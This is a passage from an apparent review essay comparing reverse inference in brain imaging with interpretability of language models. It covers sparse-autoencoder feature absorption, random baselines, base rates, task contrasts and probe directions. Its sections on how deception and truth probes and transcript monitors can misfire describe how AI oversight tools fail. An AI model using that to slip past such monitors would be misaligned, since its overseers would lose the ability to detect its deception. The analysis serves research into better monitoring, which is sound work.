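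Absorption happens because every instance of "short" is also an instance of a word that begins with S. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the letter and one for the word. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs both to be active at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can reproduce the sum at a strength of about 1.4. Training penalises total activation, so it favours the combined feature and leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short". Chanin's team confirmed this in a small artificial dataset with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another.

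They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the sparsity did not remove it. Autoencoders with few active features tended to have letter features with high precision and low sensitivity, and those with many active features tended to have the reverse. None of them matched a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations to recognise first letters, so the activations contained first-letter information that the autoencoders' letter features missed.

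Absorption makes a feature's inactivity misleading, and the feature's label doesn't show this. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, gives the example of a feature that is active on 95% of tokens beginning with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. A researcher who relies on the label "starts with S" and sees the feature inactive on "short" would conclude that the model no longer represents the spelling, though it can still spell the word. The absorbing feature's label, "short", is also incomplete because it omits that the feature represents the first letter. Chanin and colleagues worry most about features for bias or deception, where the missing cases could be the ones that matter.

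Absorption probably contributes to the decline that Tian's team measured, because larger autoencoders have more specific features that can absorb general ones. But the decline also appeared in Matryoshka autoencoders, which were designed to reduce such problems.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A high score might also come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on language models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder by fuzzing. The scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version in the largest model, but were lower in the smallest models.

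A network with random parameters can produce interpretable features because it still receives real text. Every occurrence of a word enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers mostly preserve the differences between words. As a control, Heap's team gave each occurrence of a token fresh random numbers, and interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

In the random networks, each feature was usually active on one or a few particular tokens, in both early and late layers. In the trained network, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had labels that predicted their activity well. One feature from a random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark", but the labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

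"The word Stark" would have been a correct label, and activity in that feature would be good evidence that the word is present. It would not show that the network has a concept of Stark or does anything with the word. The retina example has the same gap. A score measures how well a label predicts activity, so assigning a role that goes beyond the input requires other evidence. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores cannot show whether autoencoders find learned features in trained models, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

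In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version's labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. They conclude that current measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

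This comparison is less damaging than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point, so training can still change it substantially. When the team instead froze the part of the autoencoder that determines which inputs activate each feature at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The score therefore reflects some learning, but it hardly distinguishes a rough direction from an accurate one.

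Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because the correct answer was known. They generated activations from 3,200 directions, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common, so an autoencoder may have no feature for a rare concept.

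Both teams want researchers to report random baselines routinely. *Sparse Transformer* compares its score of 0.866 with guessing and with ordinary trained models. These comparisons support its claim that sparsity makes neurons easier to label, but it would also need to test an untrained sparse network to show how much of the score comes from learning.

### How consistently a neuron contributes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, skip labels and estimate how steadily a neuron contributes to the model's processing of one kind of text, such as programming problems. A language model's layers work by adding vectors to a running representation of each token, and each neuron supplies part of what its layer adds. For every token they examine, the team measure how far the neuron's part points in the same direction as the whole addition. They then use Bayes' theorem to estimate the average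 of these measurements and the uncertainty about it. A neuron's score is

score = estimated average − t × uncertainty

where t is about 1.7 for a sample of 100 tokens, and negative scores count as zero. Suppose two neurons both have an average contribution of 1 over 100 tokens, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 5. With the team's settings, the steady neuron scores 0.90 and the erratic one 0.18. An ordinary average would rank them equally.

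However, the penalty reflects uncertainty about the average, and that uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 tokens, the erratic neuron would score 0.92, even though its contribution would vary as much as before. The score therefore protects well against errors from small samples but measures consistency poorly when there is plenty of text.

A neuron that contributes steadily to programming problems is not necessarily selective for them, since it may contribute just as steadily to everything else. Wang and colleagues therefore also rank the neurons on a reference set of other text and skip any that come near the top of both lists. Suppressing the remaining neurons reduced performance more on the target domain than on others. But the filter uses a cut-off and does not estimate a likelihood ratio, so a neuron that ranks just below the cut-off on the reference set is kept even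 if it contributes almost as much to ordinary text as to code.

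## Which inputs set the base rate

The same feature can be nearly conclusive evidence of a concept in one collection of text and weak evidence in another. Priors and activation base rates are frequencies over a set of cases. The reference distribution is that set, including how common each kind of case is. Poldrack estimated how selective Broca's area is from the 3,222 comparisons in BrainMap, which were his reference distribution. For a network component, the reference distribution is the inputs researchers run through the network.

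### One feature in three collections of text

Suppose a feature is active on 95% of the texts that contain a concept and on 1% of the texts that don't. Its likelihood ratio is 95, which is strong evidence by Jeffreys's convention. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a text contains the concept when the feature is active still depends on how common the concept is:

| Texts with the concept | Texts on which the feature is active | Probability of the concept given activity |
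|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 99% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |

In the third collection, a million texts would include 1,000 with the concept, and the feature would be active on 950 of them. It would also be active on 9,990 texts without the concept, so about ten of every eleven activations would be false alarms. Researchers who test the feature on a set where half the texts contain the concept will find that 99% of its activations are correct, but that figure would not hold for text where the concept is rare.

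The 1% can change too, because it is an average over every kind of text without the concept. Suppose the feature is labeled "military", and the other texts that activate it are all about chess. On a website where a fifth of the other texts are about chess, the feature would be active on 20% of them, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 95 to less than 5. If 5% of the site's texts were about war, a text that activated the feature would have only a 20% probability of being about war, instead of 83%. Researchers can correct for a new prior with arithmetic, but to correct the 1% they have to run the new texts through the model.

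### A BERT neuron with several meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was the first clear demonstration that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the choice of text. The team recorded the 768 neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, at a marker token that BERT adds to each sentence. They used four collections of text: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each neuron, they then read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

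On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they were reports of events that began with a date, such as one about a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. Someone who had read only the Quora sentences would have labelled the neuron "song titles" and misread its activity on most of Wikipedia.

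To find out how common this was, the team had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or ten random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
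|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns each, on average, across the four collections.

The annotators did not simply imagine the patterns, since they agreed on one in only 14% of the random sets. But the top sentences for a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons, had patterns just as often as those for a single neuron. Finding a pattern therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the hypothesis that a neuron has a meaning that an arbitrary direction lacks. The numbers are small, and a random direction may partly overlap with directions that BERT does use, so the result does not show that the neurons encode nothing.

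### Why almost any direction looked meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three explanations. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of English and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which collection most sentences came from. So the Quora question and the novel sentence furthest along a given direction can have similar activations but nothing else in common.

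This explains why the patterns change between collections. The team thinks there are patterns at all because BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours. They checked this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two matched more closely for directions with a pattern than for directions without one. The difference was clear across all the collections together, but not in each of the two Wikipedia collections alone.

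The third explanation is annotator error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

BERT also has some directions with a stable meaning. The team checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs had such a trend. Only 1.9% had one in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Most trends found in one collection would therefore not hold in all the others.

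Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dataset carefully or confirm a label on several datasets. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how networks change during training, proposes a harder test. An explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs that keep the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. For neuron 221, such inputs might be song titles in sentences that are not questions.

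Newer work on sparse autoencoders also finds instability, but its cause is less clear. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled and scored about 250 features from each of two language models on four collections of text: the Pile (a mixture that researchers use for training), web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. Average scores hardly changed between collections, but the scores of individual features did. The team measured agreement as the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. Across the four collections, agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, depending on the model and the kind of score. Agreement was also poor, at most 0.35, when the team drew different examples from the same collection. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably sampling noise,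 and it doesn't show that the features mean different things in different texts.

Activation base rates depended on the text. Of 300 features from the smaller model, 258 were active at least once in the sample from the Pile, but only 215 in the sample from Wikipedia. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 5% of an autoencoder's features were never active on one sample of text, but only 1% were never active on text closer to the autoencoder's training data. A researcher who used the first of these two samples could wrongly conclude that some working features were useless.

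One remedy is to measure the uncertainty in a neuron's label. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeatedly resamples the inputs, labels the neuron each time, and produces a set of possible concepts with a stated probability of including the true one. This would protect against a label that depends on one chance sample, but resampling cannot add kinds of input that the dataset lacks.

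### What the strongest activations leave out

Bolukbasi and colleagues read only the top ten sentences, and many labelling methods also use only the inputs that activate a component most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect these inputs account for. They set the neurons of ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, to zero one at a time and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and error on each of 50,000 photographs.

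| Photographs, from the strongest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 photographs mattered about nine times as much as an average one, but there were only 15 of them. The top inputs may account for a larger share of the total for autoencoder features, which are inactive on most inputs, than for ordinary neurons, which are often active to some degree.

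A neuron's weaker activations can come from different inputs than its strongest ones. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Based on its top 15 photographs, it would be labeled "skiing". But moderate activations are more common than extreme ones, so when the neuron is active on a new photograph, the activation will usually be moderate and the photograph may show a dog.

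In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts, using images they had biased so that squares appeared on the left more often than chance. The six images with the highest score for "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. Of six random images with a score near zero, three were other shapes on the left and two were squares elsewhere. The network had learned to use position as a clue, but this was visible only where the evidence from shape was weak. Six images illustrate the effect rather than measure it, but the bias was known in advance.

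Researchers can avoid this problem by sampling the whole range of activity. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared two ways to do this for an image network. The researchers judged that points spaced evenly between the lowest and highest activation gave the most informative pictures. Points spread in proportion to the data fell mostly near zero, where most activations lie. Neuronpedia's ten bands of activation strength follow a similar idea.

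Sampling equally from each activation band is good for writing a label, but it gives the wrong precision unless researchers correct for how common each band is. Suppose 5% of a feature's activations are strong, 25% are moderate and 70% are weak, and the label fits 100%, 80% and 30% of them, respectively. A test with equal numbers from each band would give a precision of 70%, but the precision weighted by frequency is 46%. Counting only strong activations as evidence would raise the precision to 100% but miss 89% of the activations that fit the label.

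### Choosing the text

The right reference distribution depends on what the researcher wants to infer. Text like the language model's training data is a sensible choice for assigning a role to a component, because it is broad enough to include unrelated uses of that component. A researcher is more likely to discover that a feature responds to both war and chess by testing it on a wide sample of documents than on a month of customer-service chats.

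How often a feature is active in documents is a poorer guide to what its activity means in a conversation than in a document. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained an autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations over documents, then used it on chat conversations with versions of the model that had been through further training. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features and allows 64 to be active on each token, so an average feature is active on about one token in 33,000, whatever the text. If some features are active more often in chat than in documents, others must be active less often, so frequencies from documents can be too high or too low for chat.

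Chat logs are the better reference when the question is what a model is doing with its users, since they contain the right mixture of subjects. But they are private, and they may contain only a handful of cases of a rare concern, such as someone seeking help with a violent crime. The mixture also changes when the product or its users change. If chess seldom comes up in the logs, the label "military" can look perfect for a feature that also responds to chess, then become unreliable when more chess players start using the model.

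For a model that works through long tasks with tools such as a command line, developers would need to measure the base rate on transcripts of that work, which contain a lot of code and program output. If a transcript is 50,000 tokens long, a feature that is active on one token in 33,000 will be active about 1.5 times per transcript on average, even when nothing unusual is happening. Finding the feature active somewhere in a transcript is then almost no evidence that something unusual happened. A hundred such transcripts hold five million tokens, but the tokens in one transcript all come from the same task, so for many purposes the sample is closer to 100 cases.

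Curated tests, in which researchers collect texts with and without a concept, are the most practical way to measure sensitivity to something rare. Their weakness is in the texts without the concept, because a small rate of false activations can matter enormously. Return to the concept that occurs in 0.1% of texts, and a feature with a sensitivity of 95%:

| Activity on texts without the concept | Probability of the concept given activity | Chance of no false activation in 100 texts |
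|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99% |

A test with 100 such texts could easily produce a perfect result in all three cases, although the feature is nearly useless in the first and good in the third. It is better to measure sensitivity on curated cases and false activations on many thousands of ordinary texts from the setting where the feature will be used. The prior has to come from that setting too. If readers can recognise the concept, the prior is usually estimated by having people read a sample.

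### Published experiments and natural photographs

BrainMap and Neurosynth resemble a very large set of curated tests, with the great advantage that each result comes with some description of the experiment. But Poldrack and Yarkoni both acknowledged that the frequencies in these databases reflect what researchers chose to study. Neuroscientists have no equivalent of a model's training text, such as a record of what a brain has processed over its lifetime, that would give them more realistic frequencies.

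Some researchers use large collections of photographs instead of the older method of comparing hand-picked categories, such as faces and places. Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, argue that the older method limits researchers to hypotheses they already have. They used fMRI scans of four people who had each seen 10,000 everyday photographs three times. With such data, researchers can find that a region prefers something nobody thought to test. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, argue that a single neuron can seem uninterpretable because traditional studies use only hundreds or thousands of images, and none of them may be the kind it responds to most.

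Descriptions based on natural photographs may still reflect the collection the photographs came from. Grosbard's team describe the voxels in a region that responds to bodies as preferring people in athletic activities, especially surfing and skiing. Their photographs came from COCO, which has many pictures of surfers and skiers, so the description may partly reflect COCO, much as "song titles" partly reflected Quora. Objects also occur together in photographs, and the team acknowledge that correlations alone cannot fully separate a real preference from such associations. Photographs also help little with the processes that reverse inference is usually about, such as anxiety, because nobody knows how many of the 10,000 photographs made the viewer anxious.

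### Inputs made to order

Researchers can also generate inputs that test a specific idea about a component. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) starts from a single activation in a language model and looks for other inputs that produce nearly the same one. If "John is a doctor" and "Mary is a doctor" give similar activations, and "John hates apples" gives a different one, the activation probably encodes the profession and not the name.

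Random text almost never lands close to a chosen activation, so the team trained a generator to write inputs that do. In effect, it draws an input x with a probability of

P(x | z) ∝ P(x) × k(distance between z(x) and z)

where z is the chosen activation, z(x) is the activation that x produces, and k is a function that shrinks as the distance grows. P(x) is how common x is in the text that the generator learned from. The team then test a hypothesis by its "feature consistency rate", the share of generated inputs that have the same value as the original for some property, such as the profession.

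They tried this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When [A] and [B] went to the store, [A] gave a drink to", where the model should continue with B's name. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Earlier research had already found that the five heads that best preserved B's name raise or lower the probability that the model answers with it. On average, 3.5% of the generated sentences fell too far from the target activation, compared with 10.2% for an earlier method.

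This still requires a reference distribution, which is P(x). The generator learned only from sentences written for the task, so the results show what distinguishes those sentences from one another. The same head might do something else on text from a novel. The consistency rate also depends on P(x). If 90% of the training sentences were about doctors, the generated sentences would mostly be about doctors even if the activation encoded nothing about professions. Researchers should therefore compare the rate with how common the property is in the training sentences.

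Two of the 2026 brain studies use generated images to check a description in words. Lad and colleagues worked with neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys, V1 and V4. For each neuron they had a "digital twin", a network trained to predict its response to any image. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and kept the 15 with the strongest predicted responses.
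2. A language model read detailed captions of these 15 and wrote a description of what the neuron prefers.
3. An image generator drew new pictures from the description.
4. The team rotated, scaled and shifted the pictures to suit the neuron, and used the twin to predict its response.

For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best new picture produced a response above the 95th percentile for natural photographs. Random photographs, adjusted in the same way, did so for 8.8%. Some of the descriptions must therefore capture something real about the twin. But the test only shows whether a picture that fits the description can activate the neuron strongly, not which other pictures can. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs also exceed the 95th percentile, and a reverse inference would be wrong for those that do not fit the description. The team acknowledge that the photographs overlap heavily with the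 training data of the models they used, so the descriptions may fail on other kinds of images.

Grosbard and colleagues used edited photographs to test descriptions of what voxels respond to. They trained a network to predict each voxel's response, identified which parts of a photograph the prediction depended on, and had a language model describe them. An image editor then removed the described feature from photographs that activated the voxel, or added it to ones that did not. The predicted response fell after removals and rose after additions. Editing keeps the rest of the photograph roughly the same, so it separates the effects of objects that tend to occur together better than collecting more photographs would.

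In both studies, the responses to the new images are predictions from a network. Grosbard's team describe their evidence as causal for the model but correlational for the brain, and their network explained only about 30% of the variation in voxel responses on average. Lad's team kept only neurons that the twin predicted well, which left 52% of those recorded in V4. They regard showing the images to the monkeys as an essential next step.

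Generated inputs can also vary with the method used to make them. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a neuron in an image network for which different methods produced very different pictures, often little more than textures. Even a perfect generator cannot supply a base rate. It can show that a neuron responds to eyes or a feature responds to chess, but how often eyes or chess appear depends on where the researcher intends to use the label.

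## Task contrasts and the assumption of pure insertion

Each activation that Poldrack counted in BrainMap was a contrast, the difference in activity between a task and a comparison task. To attribute that difference to one mental process, a researcher has to assume that the tasks differ only in that process. If the assumption is false, the researcher assigns the region the wrong role, and more studies of the same design will not correct the error. Researchers who look for directions in a language model by comparing two sets of prompts depend on the same assumption.

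### Timing the mind by subtraction

The method began with Franciscus Donders, a Dutch physiologist. Until his work, many scientists had assumed that the mental steps between seeing a signal and responding to it took no time, according to Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders*. In the early 1860s Donders and his student De Jaager measured reaction times in three tasks, and he published the method in *The speed of mental processes* (1868). He thought that each task added one step to the one before:

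1. In the simple task, a person responds as soon as any signal appears, which takes perception and a movement.
2. In the go/no-go task, the person responds to one signal and ignores the others, so they must also tell the signals apart.
3. In the choice task, each signal has its own response, so they must also choose between responses.

If the three tasks took 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds, subtraction would give 40 milliseconds for telling the signals apart and 50 for choosing a response. But someone who already knows which button to press can have a finger ready before the light comes on. Having to choose prevents this, so it may also slow the movement, in which case the 50 milliseconds would include that delay as well as the time spent choosing.

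The psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a way to avoid this problem in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). Experimenters keep the task the same and make individual steps harder. Suppose that blurring a digit slows responses by 50 milliseconds and an awkward arrangement of buttons slows them by 80. If the two changes affect separate steps, together they should slow responses by 130 milliseconds. A different total suggests that they affect at least one of the same steps.

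Comparing tasks and varying the difficulty of steps within a task can lead to opposite conclusions. Researchers who compared many tasks concluded that lack of sleep impairs all thinking. Sanders and colleagues, who varied the difficulty of steps within a task, found that it slowed people's identification of what they saw but not their choice of response. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) suggests that the conclusions may differ because every measurable task involves perception. Every task would then get worse without sleep, even if only perception suffered.

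### From reaction times to blood flow

Petersen, Fox, Posner and colleagues (1988) applied subtraction to brain activity in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*. They used PET to measure blood flow during four tasks of increasing complexity: looking at a fixation point, seeing or hearing nouns without responding, repeating the nouns aloud, and saying a verb that suited each noun, such as "eat" for "cake". They subtracted the blood flow in each task from that in the next and reported only increases. *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years of PET* lists the functions they assigned to these increases.

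| Subtraction | Regions and the functions assigned to them |
|---|---|
| Passive words minus fixation | Left extrastriate cortex: the form of written words. Left temporoparietal cortex: the form of spoken words |
| Repeating minus passive words | Left premotor cortex, left insula and supplementary motor area: planning speech. Rolandic cortex: carrying out the movements |
| Verbs minus repeating | Left ventral prefrontal cortex: links between meanings. Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex: generating words. Anterior cingulate: selecting responses |

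The last subtraction is the least secure. Someone who says "eat" in response to "cake" has to think about what "cake" means, but also search for candidate verbs, settle on one and refrain from repeating the noun. Any of these could cause the extra blood flow. This ambiguity leaves room for Gold and Buckner's later suggestion that the "meaning" region handles controlled processing of any kind.

### Pure insertion as an equation

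Subtraction also needs the processes that both tasks share to run in the same way in each. This is pure insertion, the assumption that adding a process leaves the others unchanged. For two processes P and Q, let each letter equal 1 when the process is engaged and 0 when it is not. A region's activity can then be written as

activity = b + pP + qQ + rPQ

where b is the activity with neither process, p is what P adds on its own and q is what Q adds on its own. The last term is the interaction, the extra activity that appears only when both are engaged. Pure insertion means that r = 0, so that P adds p whether or not Q is present.

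Suppose a researcher measures all four combinations:

| | Without Q | With Q |
|---|---|---|
| Without P | 10 | 13 |
| With P | 14 | 22 |

Adding P to a task without Q appears to raise the measurement by 4, but adding it to a task with Q appears to raise it by 9. Pure insertion predicts 17 for the task with both, but the measured value is 22, so r = 5. Of the increase of 9, 5 comes from the combination, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to P.

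Petersen's design could not have revealed this, because it adds processes in only one order. A researcher who measured only 10, 13 and 22 would conclude that Q adds 3 and P adds 9. Someone who added P first and measured 10, 14 and 22 would conclude that P adds 4 and Q adds 8. Sternberg notes that Posner, one of Petersen's co-authors, and Marcus Raichle later proposed checking whether the steps in such a series add up to the difference between the first task and the last. By simple algebra they always do (3 + 9 and 4 + 8 both make 12).

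A real test needs the fourth task. With A₀ for the activity in the task with neither process, A₁ and A₂ for the tasks with one of them and A₃ for the task with both, Sternberg's prediction is

A₃ − A₂ = A₁ − A₀

and it should hold at every point in the brain. For the 1988 study, one could ask whether finding a verb adds the same activity when people only think of it as when they say it aloud.

Failing the test does not prove that one process changed the other. Sternberg points out that researchers seldom examine whether contributions to the signal add. If they multiplied instead, P would raise activity by 40% and Q by 30%, and the expected value for both together would be 18.2. Someone who assumed that they add would expect 17, so a measured 18.2 would look like an interaction. The signal also rises when inhibitory neurons are active, so it could conceivably increase when a process drops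 out of a task.

### Factorial, conjunction and parametric designs

Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argued that pure insertion does not hold for the way neurons carry out mental processes, and that researchers should measure interactions instead of assuming there are none. A factorial design does this by including every combination of the processes, as in the table above. It estimates the main effect of each process, which is its average effect over the other conditions (6.5 for P), and separately estimates the interaction.

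"The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction" (Friston et al., 1996) reports an experiment that independently varied whether people recognised an object and whether they retrieved the sound of a name. Retrieving a name without seeing an object did not activate the inferotemporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain, but retrieval strongly changed the area's response to objects. A subtraction without objects would have suggested that the area has no part in retrieving names, while the factorial design implicated it in retrieval during object naming. The area's contribution remains uncertain, because people may look more closely at an object they have to name, which would raise the area's response even if no retrieval took place there.

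Price and Friston (1997), in *Cognitive Conjunction*, proposed a design that does not need pure insertion. The researcher uses several pairs of tasks, with the tasks in each pair differing in the process of interest, and looks for activity common to all the pairs. Retrieving a name activated the left thalamus, the left frontal operculum, the rear underside of the left temporal lobe and the middle of the cerebellum, whether people were naming words, objects, letters or colours. The result cannot depend on one particular baseline. But the process of interest must still be the only one that differs within each pair, which is hard to arrange, and the conjunction would miss a region that helps retrieve names only for objects. Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, therefore combined conjunctions with interactions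 in a factorial design. The conjunction shows what the tasks have in common, and the interactions show what is specific to each.

Researchers can also vary how much of a process a task requires, instead of adding or removing the process. In such a parametric design, people might remember one, two, four or six digits while the researcher looks for regions whose activity rises with the number of digits. The course slides *Experimental design* include both linear and nonlinear versions. Making a task harder may also change how people do it. Someone with six digits to remember may start grouping them into pairs, so a region active only at six might reflect the grouping.

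### Functional localisers

Many laboratories use a contrast to find a region and then study that region with other experiments. In a functional localiser for faces, each person first sees faces and objects, and the researcher selects the voxels that respond more to faces. The researcher then treats the average response of those voxels in later scans as the response of the person's "fusiform face area". In 2006 the journal *NeuroImage* published a dispute about this practice.

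In *Divide and conquer*, Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended functional localisers, which are separate scans used to find an area in each person. Functional areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging a group by coordinates mixes each area with its neighbours. The face area's preference for faces was stronger when researchers located it in each person than when they located it from the group average. A localiser also narrows the search from tens of thousands of voxels to a few regions, which makes small effects easier to detect. Saxe and colleagues thought the usual corrections for searching the whole brain were so severe that many people avoided them, and found that 49% of 1,705 articles in one database reported only uncorrected results. Using a separate scan to choose the voxels also prevents researchers from picking the voxel with the largest predicted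 effect and then presenting that same effect as the result.

On the other side, Friston, Rotshtein, Geng and colleagues (2006) argued in *A critique of functional localisers* that a localiser is a factorial design with some of its conditions missing. Suppose the localiser compares faces with objects while people do a memory task, and the main experiment shows faces during some other task. Because the main experiment includes no objects, it cannot show whether the voxels prefer faces to the same degree in the second task. Friston and Henson (2006) wrote in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* that separate localisers implicitly assume that a region's selectivity does not depend on context. This assumption is pure insertion applied to a region's role, and a reverse inference from the face area in a new task relies on it.

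Friston and Henson also rightly rejected the argument about statistical power, since any analysis that restricts its search to the same small volume gains the same power. Saxe and colleagues had worried that a factorial experiment uses the same data to find a region and to measure the effect that defined it. Friston and Henson replied that researchers would test only the other effects, which are independent of the defining effect in the way that the sum of two independent numbers is independent of their difference. This requires the two numbers to be equally variable. If responses to faces varied much more than responses to objects, the sum and the difference would be correlated, and selecting voxels by one could bias the estimate of the other.

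The objection about context is more serious, but researchers can meet it without abandoning localisers by repeating the original condition in the new experiment. Epstein and Kanwisher found a region that responded more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. In a second experiment, they showed the furnished rooms again, along with the same rooms emptied and the same rooms with the furniture rearranged at random. The region responded as strongly to empty rooms as to furnished ones, which suggested that it was responding to the layout of the space. Repeating the furnished rooms let them compare the new responses directly with the response to the original condition.

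Saxe and colleagues also disagreed with Friston and Henson about naming regions. Saxe and colleagues called a name "a tool, not a conclusion". Friston and Henson complained that people outside the field think faces are processed in the "face area", although the same contrast also finds regions in the occipital and superior temporal cortex. They suspected that localisers would disappear within years, but that has not happened. *Subject-specific functional localizers increase sensitivity and functional resolution of multi-subject analyses* restated the case for them in 2012, and researchers have since used them on language models.

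### Contrasts between prompts

To find a direction for a concept in a language model, researchers write prompts that involve the concept and matching prompts that do not. Each matched couple is a contrast pair. They record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

d = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The result, d, is a difference-in-means direction. Researchers score a new text by multiplying its activations by the matching numbers in d and adding up the products. Treating a high score as a sign that the concept is present is a reverse inference.

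In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built a wider programme on contrasts of this kind, to read concepts such as honesty from a model and to change its behaviour. They named their reading technique linear artificial tomography, after brain imaging. It takes the main direction along which the differences between paired activations vary, instead of their average, but it is affected just as much by anything else that differs within the pairs.

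A pair of prompts meant to isolate deception might be "Answer truthfully: is the bridge safe?" and "You are a swindler selling a rotten bridge to a trusting old couple. Lie to them: is the bridge safe?" Only the second asks for a lie, but it is also more than three times as long, involves crime and money, has a sinister tone, and sets up a role-play. The difference between the activations reflects all of these differences.

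Suppose the instruction to lie shifts the activations by a distance of 1, and the swindler story shifts them by a distance of 2 in a perpendicular direction. The pair gives a direction d that is the sum of the two shifts. Measured from the plain truthful prompt, the four possible combinations score as follows:

| | Told to tell the truth | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0 | 1 |
| Swindler story | 4 | 5 |

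The direction separates the two original prompts, with values of 0 and 5. A threshold halfway between them labels a truthful answer in the swindler story as deceptive and a lie in reply to the plain question as honest. Averaging thousands of pairs would not help if the lying prompts always included a villain, because averaging cancels only the differences that vary from pair to pair.

A factorial set of prompts would include all four cells and estimate the effect of lying within each row. A third row, with an equally long story about an honest surveyor, would separate the length and the role-play format from the criminal topic. The researcher could also check for an interaction by comparing the shift that lying causes in each row. If the shifts point in different directions, the model may not have a single direction for lying. Saxe and colleagues objected that extra conditions take scanning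 time from the important ones. Running another thousand prompts through a language model takes little compute, so the main difficulty is choosing the right factors.

### Directions that mixed two things

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found an interaction of this sort in *Truth is Universal*. They compared activations for true and false statements, some affirmative ("Paris is in France") and some negated ("Paris is not in France"). Their model of the activations has the form

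activation ≈ m + t·g + t·n·h

where m is an average for the topic, t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction g stands for truth in general. The direction h is the interaction, and it points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

A researcher who uses only affirmative statements will find a direction proportional to g + h. Among negated statements, the difference between true and false ones is proportional to g − h, so their scores along the first direction differ by an amount proportional to |g|² − |h|². If h is longer than g, the "truth" direction gives higher scores to false negated statements than to true ones. Adding negation as a second factor was enough to reveal this problem, which the study used to explain why earlier truth detectors had failed on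 negations.

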